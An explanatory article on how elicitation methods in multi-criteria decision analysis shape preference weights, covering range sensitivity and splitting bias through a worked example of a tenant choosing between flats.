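# How elicitation shapes preference weights in multi-criteria decisions

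## What a preference weight is and how it is elicited

Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for choosing between options that differ in several respects, such as flats, airport sites or drugs that a health service might fund. An analyst lists the things that matter in the decision (the criteria), works out how well each option does on each of them, and asks somebody how much each criterion should count. The answers become numerical weights. This questioning is usually called elicitation, and the elicitor is the person or system that designs and asks the questions.

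Weights can determine which option ranks first, and they are based only on a person's answers to questions. Over about four decades, experimenters have found that those answers change with details of the questions that should not matter. Judging how serious this is requires knowing what a weight measures, which is less obvious than it seems.

### The additive model

The most common way to combine several criteria is to add them up:

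$$v(a) = \sum_i w_i \, v_i(a_i)$$

Here *a* is an option and $a_i$ is its level on criterion *i*, such as a rent of 900 euros. The function $v_i$ turns that level into a value between 0, for the worst level under consideration, and 1, for the best. The span between those two levels is the criterion's range. The weight $w_i$ is the share of total value gained by moving criterion *i* from the worst end of its range to the best, and the weights sum to one. Total scores therefore run from 0, for an option that is worst on every criterion, to 1, for one that is best on every criterion.

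For example, a tenant might choose a flat by monthly rent, commute and distance to the shops. The ranges below come from an experiment with 336 people in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026). Values are assumed to be linear, so a rent of 1,050 euros, halfway along its range, has a value of 0.5. The tenant gives 100 points to the change she values most, the drop in rent across its full range, then 50 to the full cut in the commute and 20 to the full cut in the distance to the shops. Dividing each score by the total of 170 gives the weights.

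| Criterion | Worst level | Best level | Score for the full move | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent | 1,500 euros | 600 euros | 100 | 0.588 |
| Commute | 15 km | 5 km | 50 | 0.294 |
| Distance to shops | 500 m | 100 m | 20 | 0.118 |

These weights contain a price. Spread over 900 euros, the rent weight comes to 0.000654 per euro. Spread over 10 km, the commute weight comes to 0.0294 per kilometre. Dividing one by the other gives the implied exchange rate:

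$$\frac{0.294/10}{0.588/900} = 45 \text{ euros per km}$$

This tenant's answers imply that one kilometre less of commuting is worth 45 euros a month, as is being 100 m nearer the shops. The exchange rate is much easier to dispute than the weight, because hardly anyone has an opinion on whether commuting deserves a weight of 0.294, but most people have some idea whether they would pay 45 euros a month to live a kilometre closer to work.

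The tenant now compares two flats. One costs 900 euros and is 12 km from work and 200 m from the shops. The other costs 1,200 euros and is 6 km from work and 300 m from the shops. The cheaper flat scores higher, 0.569 to 0.520. The more expensive flat saves 6 km of commuting, which is worth 270 euros to her, but it costs 300 euros more and the longer walk to the shops is worth another 45 euros against it, leaving it 75 euros short. If she had scored the commute at 64 instead of 50, each kilometre would have been worth 57.6 euros and the more expensive flat would have scored higher.

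### A weight belongs to a range

The weight of 0.588 on rent depends on the range of rents being compared, so reading it as "rent is the most important thing to her" is wrong, or at least incomplete. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, describes a job-seeker who declares salary the most important goal but would not take an otherwise worse job for 10 Finnish marks more. This is consistent because 10 marks is a tiny range. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, goes further and calls questions about how important one criterion is relative to another "meaningless". We cannot say whether saving money matters more than saving lives without specifying how much money and how many lives.

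Weights should change when a range changes, even if tastes stay the same. In the flat example, suppose every flat above 1,050 euros disappears from the market. The tenant would still pay 45 euros to cut a kilometre from her commute, but the full move on rent now saves 450 euros instead of 900, exactly what the full 10 km off the commute is worth to her. Her weights should therefore become 0.417 for rent, 0.417 for the commute and 0.167 for the shops. An analyst who kept the old weights would value a kilometre at 22.50 euros, half of what she would pay. The error can also come from the people giving the weights, who often adjust them too little when they face a new range.

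Experimenters can influence a criterion's weight by choosing its range. Sun and colleagues chose a narrow range for the distance to the shops to keep that criterion unimportant. As intended, few participants (3%) ranked it first, compared with 85% for rent.

### When adding up is legitimate

The additive formula is valid only when preferences meet certain conditions. Smith and Dyer (2021) present these conditions as an argument between themselves in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*.

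The first condition is mutual preferential independence, which means that the trade-offs a person makes among some criteria do not depend on the levels of the others. If the tenant would pay 45 euros for a kilometre when the shops are 100 m away, she would also pay 45 euros when they are 500 m away. Morton describes a house buyer who breaks this condition. She wants a park or a swimming pool nearby, but once she has one she no longer cares much about the other, so no fixed pair of weights can describe her preferences. Morton fixes this by merging the two into a single criterion, facilities for exercise.

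The second condition, difference independence, requires that the size of an improvement on one criterion not depend on the levels of the others. For example, cutting the commute from 15 km to 5 km must be as big an improvement in a cheap flat as in an expensive one. With three or more criteria, preferential independence alone guarantees that some additive function exists, but the analyst needs difference independence to justify asking about one criterion at a time.

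Smith and Dyer show how the shortcut can fail. They imagine a person for whom the value of a life is its quality, times the square root of its length, times some function of consumption. This person's trade-offs satisfy preferential independence, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. But better health adds more value to a longer life, so difference independence fails. Asked for the midpoint in value between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1.0, this person would naturally say 0.6, but the midpoint that fits the additive form is 0.447. An analyst who adds up the natural answers gets a formula that can rank the options wrongly.

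Some economists reject the idea of a "bigger improvement" because no observable choice corresponds to it. Smith proposes asking what people would pay for each improvement instead. Dyer replies that this brings back the same assumptions and adds another, that value is linear in money. The flat example makes that assumption, which is why a kilometre costs 45 euros at every level of rent. For real buyers, value may well not be linear in money. In Morton's illustration, a saving of £40,000 is worth 50 points to someone facing a price of £220,000 but only about 30 to someone facing £160,000.

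Analysts often skip these checks, as Pöyhönen points out, but they are not hard to run. For example, after a participant said two flats were equally good, Sun and colleagues changed the third criterion from its worst level to its best in both flats and asked whether they were still equally good.

### Six ways of asking

Direct rating is the simplest method. The analyst asks the tenant to rate each criterion from 0 to 100 and divides each rating by the sum, so that ratings of 90, 70 and 40 become weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. In point allocation, a similar method, the tenant divides exactly 100 points among the criteria. *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation* (Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg, 2012) cites evidence that direct rating gives more repeatable weights than point allocation, because keeping track of the remaining points adds mental effort. In their basic form,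 the questions in both methods don't mention the criteria's ranges.

In SMART, the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique, the tenant names the least important criterion, gives it 10 points, and scores the others against it. If she gives 10 to the shops, 25 to the commute and 50 to the rent, the weights match those in the table. Riabacke and colleagues warn that, because the points have no upper limit, the same person can produce quite different numbers on a second occasion. The original questions also did not account for the criteria's ranges, which the later version, SMARTS, includes.

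Swing weighting produced the scores in the flat example. The tenant imagines a flat that is worst on every criterion, at 1,500 euros, 15 km from work and 500 m from the shops. She chooses which criterion she would move to its best level first and gives that move, or swing, 100 points. She then scores each remaining swing as a proportion of the first. Morton explains this to house buyers with a story about a fairy godmother who is not sure how many wishes she has to grant and wants them in order of priority. The question includes both ends of every range, so the answer has the meaning the additive model needs. The British government's guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, describes swing weighting as "the critical element" of the analysis.

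The tradeoff procedure replaces scores with pairs of options. The analyst first finds the criterion whose full swing the tenant values most, here rent. The tenant then compares two flats, both 500 m from the shops. One costs 1,500 euros and is 5 km from work. The other is 15 km from work, and she adjusts its rent until she has no preference between the two. Suppose she stops at 1,050 euros. That rent has a value of 0.5, so the commute weight must be half the rent weight. A second pair gives the weight for the shops in the same way. If she stops at 1,320 euros, that weight is a fifth of the rent weight. The three weights sum to one, so rent gets 1/1.7, or 0.588, the commute gets 0.294 and the shops get 0.118.

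Only *n* − 1 such judgements are needed for *n* criteria, but each is hard to make, and the result depends on having the right value function. Morton's house buyer is indifferent between saving £40,000 out of a possible £100,000 and gaining 200 square feet. The saving would have a value of 0.4 on a linear value function, but it has a value of 0.5 on the buyer's curved one, so the weight of size relative to cost is 0.5.

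Pairwise comparison is the core of the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP). In *How to Make a Decision*, Saaty has the analyst ask, for every pair of criteria, which is more important to the overall goal and how strongly, on a scale from 1 (equal) through 3 (moderate), 5 (strong) and 7 (very strong) to 9 (extreme). The answers fill a table of ratios. If they were perfectly consistent, multiplying the table by the true weights would give the same weights multiplied by *n*, the number of criteria. Real answers are not quite consistent, so Saaty uses the table's principal eigenvector, the list of weights that comes closest to meeting this condition, and scales it to sum to one.

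Suppose the tenant rates rent over commute at 2, commute over shops at 3 and rent over shops at 5. The first two ratings imply 6 for the third, so the answers are slightly inconsistent. The resulting weights are 0.582 for rent, 0.309 for commute and 0.109 for shops. Saaty compares the inconsistency with the average for random answers and suggests accepting the weights if the ratio is around 10% or less. In his own house-buying example, the family's 28 comparisons of eight criteria gave a ratio of 16.9%.

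The best-worst method needs fewer comparisons than AHP. *Best-Worst Method* (Rezaei, 2026) describes five steps: list the criteria, pick the most and least important, compare the most important with each of the others on a scale from 1 to 9, compare each of the others with the least important on the same scale, and compute the weights. This takes 2*n* − 3 judgements, or 13 for Saaty's eight criteria. The computation finds the weights that minimise the largest difference between any ratio of weights and the corresponding answer. With the tenant's same answers of 2, 3 and 5, it gives weights of 0.575, 0.314 and 0.111. These differ slightly from the AHP weights, but the two methods would give identical weights if her answers were perfectly consistent.

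In the standard form of both methods, people are asked about importance rather than swings. Researchers disagree about whether AHP belongs to value theory. Pöyhönen treats it as another weighting method, on the grounds that the questions are nearly the same. But weights from importance questions fit the additive model only if the person happened to have the right ranges in mind while answering.

### Procedure invariance

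Procedure invariance is the requirement that logically equivalent ways of asking yield the same preferences. If the tenant's values are linear and she scores the rent swing at 100 and the commute swing at 50, procedure invariance requires her to stop at 1,050 euros in the tradeoff procedure. If she stops at 900 euros instead, the implied exchange rate is 60 euros per kilometre, and the flat nearer to work ranks above the cheaper one. The two answers cannot both describe one settled preference unless the linear value function was wrong.

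Pöyhönen compared direct rating, SMART, swing weighting, the tradeoff procedure and AHP, and found that they yielded different weights. A person could answer a question about importance in general differently from one about a swing from 1,500 to 600 euros without contradicting herself, because the two questions differ in content. A mismatch between swing weighting and the tradeoff procedure is stronger evidence against procedure invariance, since both concern the same changes over the same ranges.

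One disputed explanation for such mismatches is that people construct their weights at least partly while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes preferences in general as "often constructed—not merely revealed" by elicitation.

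## Weights that do not follow the range of outcomes

Researchers can check whether people give the kind of weight the additive model needs by simply changing a criterion's range and asking for the weights again. Few tests of elicitation are as clean, because if tastes have not changed, arithmetic alone determines how much each weight should change.

### How far a weight should move

Assume that value rises in a straight line along criterion *i*, whose range is $R_i$ units wide. Each unit is then worth $w_i/R_i$. If the range shrinks to $r_i$ and tastes stay the same, there are fewer units but each is worth what it was before, so the weight becomes $w_i r_i/R_i$. Halving the range halves the weight. The weights no longer sum to one, and dividing each by the new total gives

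$$w_i' = \frac{w_i \, r_i/R_i}{\sum_j w_j \, r_j/R_j}$$

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, derive a version that also covers curved value functions. In this version, the ratio of the new range to the old one is calculated from differences in value rather than in kilometres or euros.

In the flat example, suppose every flat more than 10 km from work is removed, so the commute range narrows from 5–15 km to 5–10 km. The tenant's score for the full commute move should fall from 50 to 25, because 5 km at 45 euros per km is worth 225 euros to her, a quarter of the 900-euro range in rent. Her weights become 0.690 for rent, 0.172 for the commute and 0.138 for the shops. The commute weight drops by about 41% rather than half because the total of her scores also falls.

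If she leaves the score at 50, the implied exchange rate doubles from 45 to 90 euros per kilometre, which can lead her to choose the wrong flat. For example, one flat costs 900 euros and is 9 km from work, while another costs 1,100 euros and is 6 km from work. Both are equally far from the shops. The 3 km are worth 135 euros to her, so she should not pay 200 euros for them. At 90 euros per kilometre, they appear to be worth 270 euros, so the more expensive flat looks better. Even if she adjusts the score halfway, to 37.5, the more expensive flat still looks better by 2.50 euros.

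### How far people move it

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked 24 psychology students to use SMART to weight six criteria for choosing a flat and six for siting a liquefied gas plant. The students then saw nearly the same options again, with a wider or narrower range on the first criterion, and gave new weights. The instructions had told them to take ranges into account. The 20 students who managed the task produced 40 revised weights. Of these, 19 moved in the right direction, 16 moved in the wrong direction, and only one was correct. One student's weight on break-ins per year should have risen from 0.221 to 0.361 but rose only to 0.243.

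Many of the required changes in that experiment were small enough to be hidden by ordinary inconsistency in people's answers, so a second experiment made the problem as easy as possible. It used two criteria, a car's fuel economy and how heavy it is, and the experimenters supplied the starting weights of 0.667 and 0.333. They then told 69 students that someone had found a way to double every car's mileage, from 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon to 20, 40 and 60. This should change the ratio of the weights from 2:1 to 4:1. The experimenters asked 34 of the students whether the weights should change at all; 24 said no, and five gave exactly the right answer. The experimenters gave the other 35 students a longer explanation, which included the fact that the weights should change. This seems to have confused them, as 14 moved the weight the wrong way and 7 the right way.

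The answer counted as correct in the car problem assumes that every extra mile per gallon is worth the same, but a driver who thinks about fuel bills would care about the gallons saved. Going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons over 100 miles, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3. For that driver the range has halved and the weight should fall, so some of the 14 "wrong" answers may have been sensible. The answer of the 24 students who saw no reason for any change is harder to defend, because the range changed whether it is measured in miles per gallon or gallons saved.

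Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspected that the word "importance" was part of the reason weights did not follow the range of outcomes. People talk about importance as a stable property ("money is always the most important consideration") and can rank criteria without seeing any options. They may do this by imagining plausible options, with ranges drawn from experience. They would then change their weights only if the world changed enough to make those ranges implausible. If so, a stated weight is based on a range that the analyst doesn't know.

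### Putting a number on the shortfall

The usual measure of how well people adjust comes from von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*. Let $w$ be the weight before the range changes, $w^*$ the weight that the range rule requires afterwards, and $\hat{w}$ the weight the person actually gives. The range sensitivity index is

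$$\text{RSI} = \frac{\dfrac{\hat{w}}{1-\hat{w}} - \dfrac{w}{1-w}}{\dfrac{w^*}{1-w^*} - \dfrac{w}{1-w}}$$

The index is 1 for a full adjustment, 0 for none, and negative for a move in the wrong direction. Each fraction compares the criterion's weight with the combined weight of all the others, which removes the effect of rescaling the weights to sum to one. If the tenant changes only her commute score, the index is the fall in that score divided by the 25 points it should have fallen. If she stops at 40, a fall of 10 points, the index is 0.4. The student who moved the break-in weight from 0.221 to 0.243 has an index of 0.13.

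Von Nitzsch and Weber tested two methods. In the direct ratio method, people state how much more important one criterion is than another. In the regression procedure, the analyst infers weights statistically from people's evaluations of whole options. People adjusted their weights too little to the range of outcomes under both methods, though the regression weights came closer. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives the index values as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34, and lists a 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler that found the same mean.

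These methods don't include swing weighting, which analysts often recommend as the remedy. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested it in two experiments, alongside direct importance ratings and the tradeoff procedure. Direct ratings hardly changed with the range, while swing and tradeoff weights changed, but by less than the rule requires. The table below takes the index values that Monat reports for Fischer's experiments and applies them to the tenant, whose commute score should fall from 50 to 25.

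| Method | Range sensitivity index | Commute score after the range halves | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full adjustment | 1 | 25 | 45 euros per km |
| Tradeoff procedure | 0.63 to 0.78 | 34.3 to 30.5 | 62 to 55 euros per km |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 34.5 | 62 euros per km |
| Direct rating | 0.12 | 47 | 85 euros per km |
| No adjustment | 0 | 50 | 90 euros per km |

Swing weights therefore made 62% of the required adjustment, about five times as much as direct ratings did. This is enough in the flat example, where the right flat ranks first whenever the index is above about 0.52. But the tenant still overvalues a kilometre by 38%, and two flats closer together in value would be ranked in the wrong order.

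Fischer proposes that people take range into account to the extent that the task forces them to compare differences in value across criteria. Direct rating requires no such comparison, swing weighting requires one, and the tradeoff procedure consists almost entirely of them. This fits the order of the results but doesn't explain why swing weights fall so far short when the question states the range. Stewart and Ely, who found the same problem in 1984 with swing weights for pollution control, thought that their participants were expressing "general values or attitudes toward the criteria". People apparently read "from 10 km to 5 km" and still answer partly about commuting in general. The tradeoff procedure has a higher index but is not a safe alternative either, since Fischer found that it gave the most important criterion more weight than either of the other methods did.

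Lin (2013), in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, extended the comparison to the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP). Lin used a bottom-up order, in which people evaluate the options before weighting the criteria. Supporters of AHP can argue that this order leads people to take ranges into account, because they know what is at stake when they set the weights. The AHP weights were still significantly less sensitive to range than swing or tradeoff weights, so seeing the options first apparently does not replace asking about them.

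In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' revised weights led to a different best option than the correct weights in only 3 of 40 cases. When one option is well ahead, errors in the weights are unlikely to change which option has the highest additive score. They are more likely to do so when total scores are close, particularly if the options barely differ on a criterion that people consider very important.

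### When a constant weight is the right answer

Weights that do not change with the range of outcomes are not always evidence of a mistake. Beattie and Baron ran six experiments in 1991, and according to Monat, the range did not affect people's weights in five of them. It did affect them in the other experiment, which used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants could not connect with anything they knew. This was reasonable, because the range was the only information participants had about what a point on the scale meant.

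Monat counts the other five experiments as failures to adjust, but whether they are depends on which measure of weight stayed constant. Suppose the tenant rates whole flats, first in a market with commutes of 5 to 15 km and then in one with commutes of 5 to 10 km, and her ratings imply 45 euros per kilometre both times. Her weight per kilometre has not changed, but her normalised weight, which the additive model uses, has fallen from 0.294 to 0.172, exactly as the range rule requires. An analyst who measures weight per kilometre would report no effect of range, while one who computes the index would report 1, or full adjustment.

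Beattie and Baron concluded that people have a "true weight" that does not vary with context. If this means a weight per unit, it is what the additive model assumes about a person with settled tastes. It is a problem only if people also state the same normalised weight whatever the range. A 1976 study by Levin, Kim and Corry is ambiguous in the same way. Students judged other students' performance from midterm and final marks, and the weights did not vary with the spread of the marks. Neither result can simply be added to Fischer's as another low score. If anything, they suggest that people can trade criteria off at a steady rate when they judge whole options, but not when they have to give a criterion a numerical weight.

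However, Goldstein (1990) found that graduate students did change their weights when the spread of rents among flats varied, and concluded that people do not keep to one global meaning of importance. Goldstein did not calculate an index, though, so it is unclear whether the students changed their weights enough.

### Fixing the range instead of the weight

If people don't adjust their weights to the range of outcomes, an analyst can choose a range that fits the weights they give. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggested this in passing, and Monat argues for it at length. Analysts usually use a local scale, which runs from the worst to the best of the available options. Monat prefers a global scale, which runs from a level the person would call terrible to one they would call excellent, whether or not any option reaches those levels.

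In Monat's main example, a buyer is choosing between an Accord at $16,100, a Saturn at $16,000 and a Cavalier at $15,900. The buyer gives price an importance of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The Accord is the best on everything except price. On a local scale, however, the $200 difference spans the whole price scale, and with uncorrected weights the Cavalier beats the Accord by 7.0 points to 3.0. Correcting the weights with an index of 0.62, Fischer's figure for swing weighting, still leaves the Cavalier ahead by 5.07 to 4.94.

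If the price scale instead runs from $20,000, which this buyer considers terrible, to $12,000, which would be excellent, the three prices score 4.875, 5 and 5.125 out of 10. The cars' price scores now barely differ, and the Accord wins with the weights unchanged. If the buyer's weights had followed the range rule perfectly, the local scale would have given the same ranking, so the argument for global scales is entirely psychological.

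Monat tested this on 42 students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, using the same three cars at about $23,000. Each person gave importance weights and swing weights. Monat combined the importance weights with global scales and the swing weights with local scales. Six people's swing weights ranked the Cavalier above the Saturn, which costs $100 more and is slightly better on fuel economy and style, but nobody's results with global scales did. In a second experiment, with plasma televisions, swing weights produced the equivalent ranking for 23% of participants and global scales for none. A third, with electric guitars, showed hardly any difference.

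Among the people whose two car rankings disagreed, the median weight on price was almost the same for two very different price ranges. Their median importance weight was 0.36 for a global range of $10,000, and their median swing weight was 0.33 for a range of $200, which is a fiftieth of the size.

The experiments are less convincing as a comparison of methods. Monat decided in advance which ranking was correct, but it isn't absurd to prefer $100 to one mile per gallon and one point of style. Monat also deliberately chose options with nearly equal prices, where local scales do worst.

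The bigger difficulty is that a global scale moves the problem from the weights to the endpoints, which matter just as much. Participants' idea of a terrible price for an ordinary family car ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, and of an excellent one from $10,000 to $22,000. Suppose the tenant says that her commute is half as important as rent. If her rent scale runs from 1,500 to 600 euros and her commute scale from 15 to 5 km, this implies 45 euros per kilometre. If she instead calls a rent of 2,100 euros terrible and 300 euros excellent, the same statement implies 90 euros per kilometre. The procedure doesn't show which of the two she meant.

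Global scaling therefore works only if the endpoints people name are the ones they had in mind when they judged importance. Monat admits that this hypothesis needs testing. Von Nitzsch and Weber's results count against it, since they found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than weights elicited over other ranges. Monat fairly replies that they never asked people for global endpoints, but the hypothesis still needs testing. When Monat asked people where their endpoints came from, those who knew the product well mostly cited experience, while those who didn't mostly cited imagination. Some used one source for the top of the scale and another for the bottom.

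Wide scales also make the model's assumptions less likely to hold. Value is less likely to be linear between 300 and 2,100 euros than between 900 and 1,100, and trade-offs among some criteria are more likely to depend on the levels of the others.

Some analysts use swing weighting with a fixed range. *Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020), an application to human resources, sets the range from a "neutral" to a "good" level, so participants compare moves from average to top performance. Bana e Costa and colleagues used similar reference levels in 2008 to evaluate bids for a Portuguese electricity company, and let options outside those levels score below 0 or above 100. The levels do not change when options are added or removed, so the weights do not need to be revised.

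Monat doubts that swing weights should be combined with global scales, because this would account for the range twice. That objection seems mistaken. A weight always belongs to the range the analyst used to scale the criterion, so a global scale needs a weight based on the swing over that same global range. The combination keeps the main advantage of Monat's approach and removes the guesswork about what "important" refers to. It doesn't guarantee that people will attend to the swing, and Fischer's 0.62 is a reason to doubt that they fully will.

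### When the range changes what people choose

The argument so far assumes that the tenant's tastes stay the same and only her stated weight is wrong. Suppose instead that a kilometre seems bigger to her after the distant flats disappear, and she would now pay 90 euros for it. She would then be right to leave her commute score at 50. Her answers are the same in both cases, so asking about weights cannot show whether her tastes have changed. Watching her choose between the same two flats in both markets can show this. If she takes the cheaper flat each time, the weight was wrong. If she switches, the range has affected the preference itself, and an analyst who "corrects" her weight will predict her choice wrongly.

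Economists have two opposing theories of how this might happen. Both assume that people choose the option with the highest

$$\sum_k g(\Delta_k)\, u_k(x_k)$$

where $u_k$ is the ordinary value of criterion *k* and $\Delta_k$ is its range, measured in value, among the options in view. In the standard model $g$ is constant. In Kőszegi and Szeidl's focusing model it rises with the range, because large differences attract attention. In the relative thinking model of Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein it falls, because a fixed difference looks smaller against a wide range, as when $50,000 between two houses seems trivial in a market that spans $2 million. Relative thinking would produce an index below 1 even in people who report their weights perfectly, and focusing would produce one above 1.

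In *Range‐Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products in a laboratory experiment and found relative thinking. Price increases that widened the range of prices led people to buy more. Somerville estimates that the average participant would pay around 17% more after a seemingly irrelevant option was added.

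Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, found the opposite with gambles. One choice was between a 70% chance of £8 and a 50% chance of £14. Castillo then added a third gamble that was worse than both and that almost nobody picked, such as a 30% chance of £8. This doubled the range of probabilities, and people moved towards the gamble with the better probability, as focusing predicts. The effect was modest. Among 207 people, it was about 4 percentage points in comparisons between groups, significant only at the 10% level. When the same people chose twice, it reached 9 points in one order and vanished in the other, and a general drift towards safer gambles during the session may partly explain this. Nearly half of the participants chose consistently whatever Castillo added.

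The range of outcomes cannot fully explain the weights either. Daviet and Webb (2019), in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, added an option inside the existing ranges. Both theories predict that this will not affect the relative choice between the original options, but choices shifted.

The findings may conflict because the direction of the effect depends on how complicated the choice is. Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, asked 1,603 people to rank four work contracts that they might actually have to carry out. Two contracts never changed, paying £2.20 for counting symbols in 9 images and £2.70 for 12. The other two, one clearly better and one clearly worse, widened either the range of pay or the range of effort. When people had only pay and the number of images to consider, the range made no difference. About 48% preferred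 the lighter contract when effort had the wide range and 47% when pay did. This near-replication of an experiment by Bushong and colleagues did not reproduce their finding of relative thinking of about 10 percentage points.

Adding two more kinds of task to every contract changed the result. With the extra tasks, 43.4% of participants preferred the lighter contract when effort had the wide range and 30.5% when pay did, a difference of 12.9 points in the direction focusing predicts. A small bonus for ranking the simpler contracts within 30 seconds produced a similar shift of 9.5 points, though the evidence that time pressure caused it is weaker (p = 0.08, against 0.01 for the extra tasks). Bondi and colleagues suggest that people focus on whatever varies most when they cannot attend to everything.

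Changing tastes are unlikely to explain most of the low index values. Decision analysis usually involves several criteria, and in the more complicated contracts people gave too much weight to a wide range, whereas people stating weights give it too little. Fischer's results are also evidence against this explanation, because a real change in taste should appear whichever method the analyst uses, yet the index was 0.12 for direct ratings and 0.62 for swing weights.

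## How the list of criteria changes the weights

The tenant in the flat example weighted three criteria, but an analyst could just as easily have given her four, because a commute takes both time and money. Suppose commuting from a flat 15 km from work takes 45 minutes each way and costs 135 euros a month in fares, while commuting from a flat 5 km away takes 15 minutes and costs 45 euros. Both time and fares rise evenly with distance between those points. Replacing "commute" with "travel time" and "travel cost" doesn't change any of the flats, so the two new criteria together should get the weight that "commute" had.

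She scored the full cut in the commute at 50 and the full drop in rent at 100. She can save at most 90 euros on fares, a tenth of the 900-euro range in rent, so fares should get 10 of the commute's 50 points and travel time the other 40. Her scores still add up to 170, and the combined weight of fares and travel time is still 0.294.

People tend to give the parts more weight than this. If she scores travel time at 45 and fares at 25, the commute's combined weight rises to 0.368 and the implied exchange rate rises from 45 to 63 euros per kilometre. The 1,200-euro flat now scores 0.560 and the 900-euro flat 0.540, which reverses the original order. The mistake is easy to catch here only because rent and fares are both in euros, and she has scored 90 euros of fares as if they were worth 225 euros of rent. The analyst could not make this check if travel time had been divided into walking and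 waiting.

### Splitting bias in experiments

Splitting bias is the tendency of a criterion to gain total weight when an analyst divides it. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) presented people with three objectives, divided into three, four, five or six criteria. According to *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025), the participants were 256 graduate students at a business school in Aachen, evaluating a future job. Objectives received significantly more weight when they were presented in more detail, under several weighting techniques. The effect was somewhat smaller when the weights were derived from judgements of whole options.

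Weber and colleagues suggest that criteria stand out more and come to mind more easily when they are spelled out. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) point out in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* that range insensitivity may also contribute. Each part of a divided criterion covers a smaller change in value than the whole did, so its score should be lower. If the tenant made no adjustment and gave each part 50, the commute's total score would double.

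Warning people about the bias does not reliably prevent it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, instructed students and local residents about the bias before asking them to weight criteria for regulating a Finnish lake and river system. Most of the students avoided the bias, but nearly all the residents showed it, and the total weight they gave a group of criteria grew in proportion to the number of criteria in it. The students' success is limited evidence that instruction works, because some of them treated the task as a calculation exercise in minimising the bias, and because residents are closer to the people whom analysts consult in real decisions.

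### Judgement or normalisation

Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that splitting a criterion could lower its weight as well as raise it, and could change the order of the criteria. They think this happens because people give numbers that mostly reflect the rank of the criteria rather than how strongly they prefer one to another, and the analyst then normalises those numbers.

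Suppose the tenant gives 10 points to the least important criterion and goes up by 10 each time. With three criteria, she gives 30 to rent, 20 to the commute and 10 to the shops, so the commute has a weight of 0.333. If the commute is split into travel time and fares, she gives 40 to rent, 30 to travel time, 20 to the shops and 10 to fares, and the commute's total weight rises to 0.40. Another tenant, whose rankings are just as consistent, might rank the commute above the shops but each of its parts below them. Her commute weight would fall from 0.333 to 0.30.

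Scores of this kind would also explain Weber and colleagues' finding that the ratio between the largest and smallest weights grew with the number of criteria. In a list scored 10, 20, 30 and so on, that ratio equals the number of criteria.

Judgement matters more than normalisation. Normalisation divides every score by the same total, which leaves the ratios between them unchanged, and those ratios determine the implied exchange rates. In the first tenant's case, the commute's score rises from two-thirds of the rent score to the same level before any normalisation. Normalisation does spread the error to other criteria. When she scored travel time at 45 and fares at 25, the weight on the shops fell from 0.118 to 0.105, although their score was still 20. In point allocation, where the total is fixed in advance, normalisation may also influence the answers.

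Another problem is that early experiments mostly measured the bias using averages. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that averages do not describe individuals and tend towards equal weights. Pöyhönen gives an example with two objectives, one divided into four parts and the other into two. On average, the four-part objective had about half the weight when people judged it whole and 0.64 when they judged its parts, close to the 0.67 it would get if all six parts had equal weights. But one participant in the same group showed almost no bias, giving it 0.77 whole and 0.79 in parts.

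The effect is real despite the objection, because if the same people answer both times, their average can't move unless some of them change their answers. But the average alone doesn't show whether a few people changed a lot or whether people moved in opposite directions.

### Flat and hierarchical weighting

In all the examples so far, the tenant compared every criterion on the list at once, which is called flat weighting. Analysts more often use hierarchical weighting, in which people compare broad objectives, then the parts within each objective, and the analyst multiplies the weights together. If an objective has a weight of 0.70 and one of its parts has a weight of 0.50 within that objective, the part's final weight is 0.35. This method requires fewer comparisons at a time, and it can also protect against splitting bias if people weight the objectives before they see the parts.

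Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose that people start from equal weights for whatever they are comparing and then adjust too little. They asked employees of an electric utility to weight environmental and economic criteria both ways, and the results supported this model. The table below applies a simple version of the model to the tenant, assuming that her answers always fall 30% of the way from her true weights to equal weights.

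| How she gives the weights | Rent | Commute in total | Shops | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.588 | 0.294 | 0.118 | 45 euros per km |
| Three criteria | 0.512 | 0.306 | 0.182 | 54 euros per km |
| Four criteria, flat | 0.487 | 0.356 | 0.157 | 66 euros per km |
| Four criteria, hierarchical | 0.512 | 0.306 | 0.182 | 54 euros per km |

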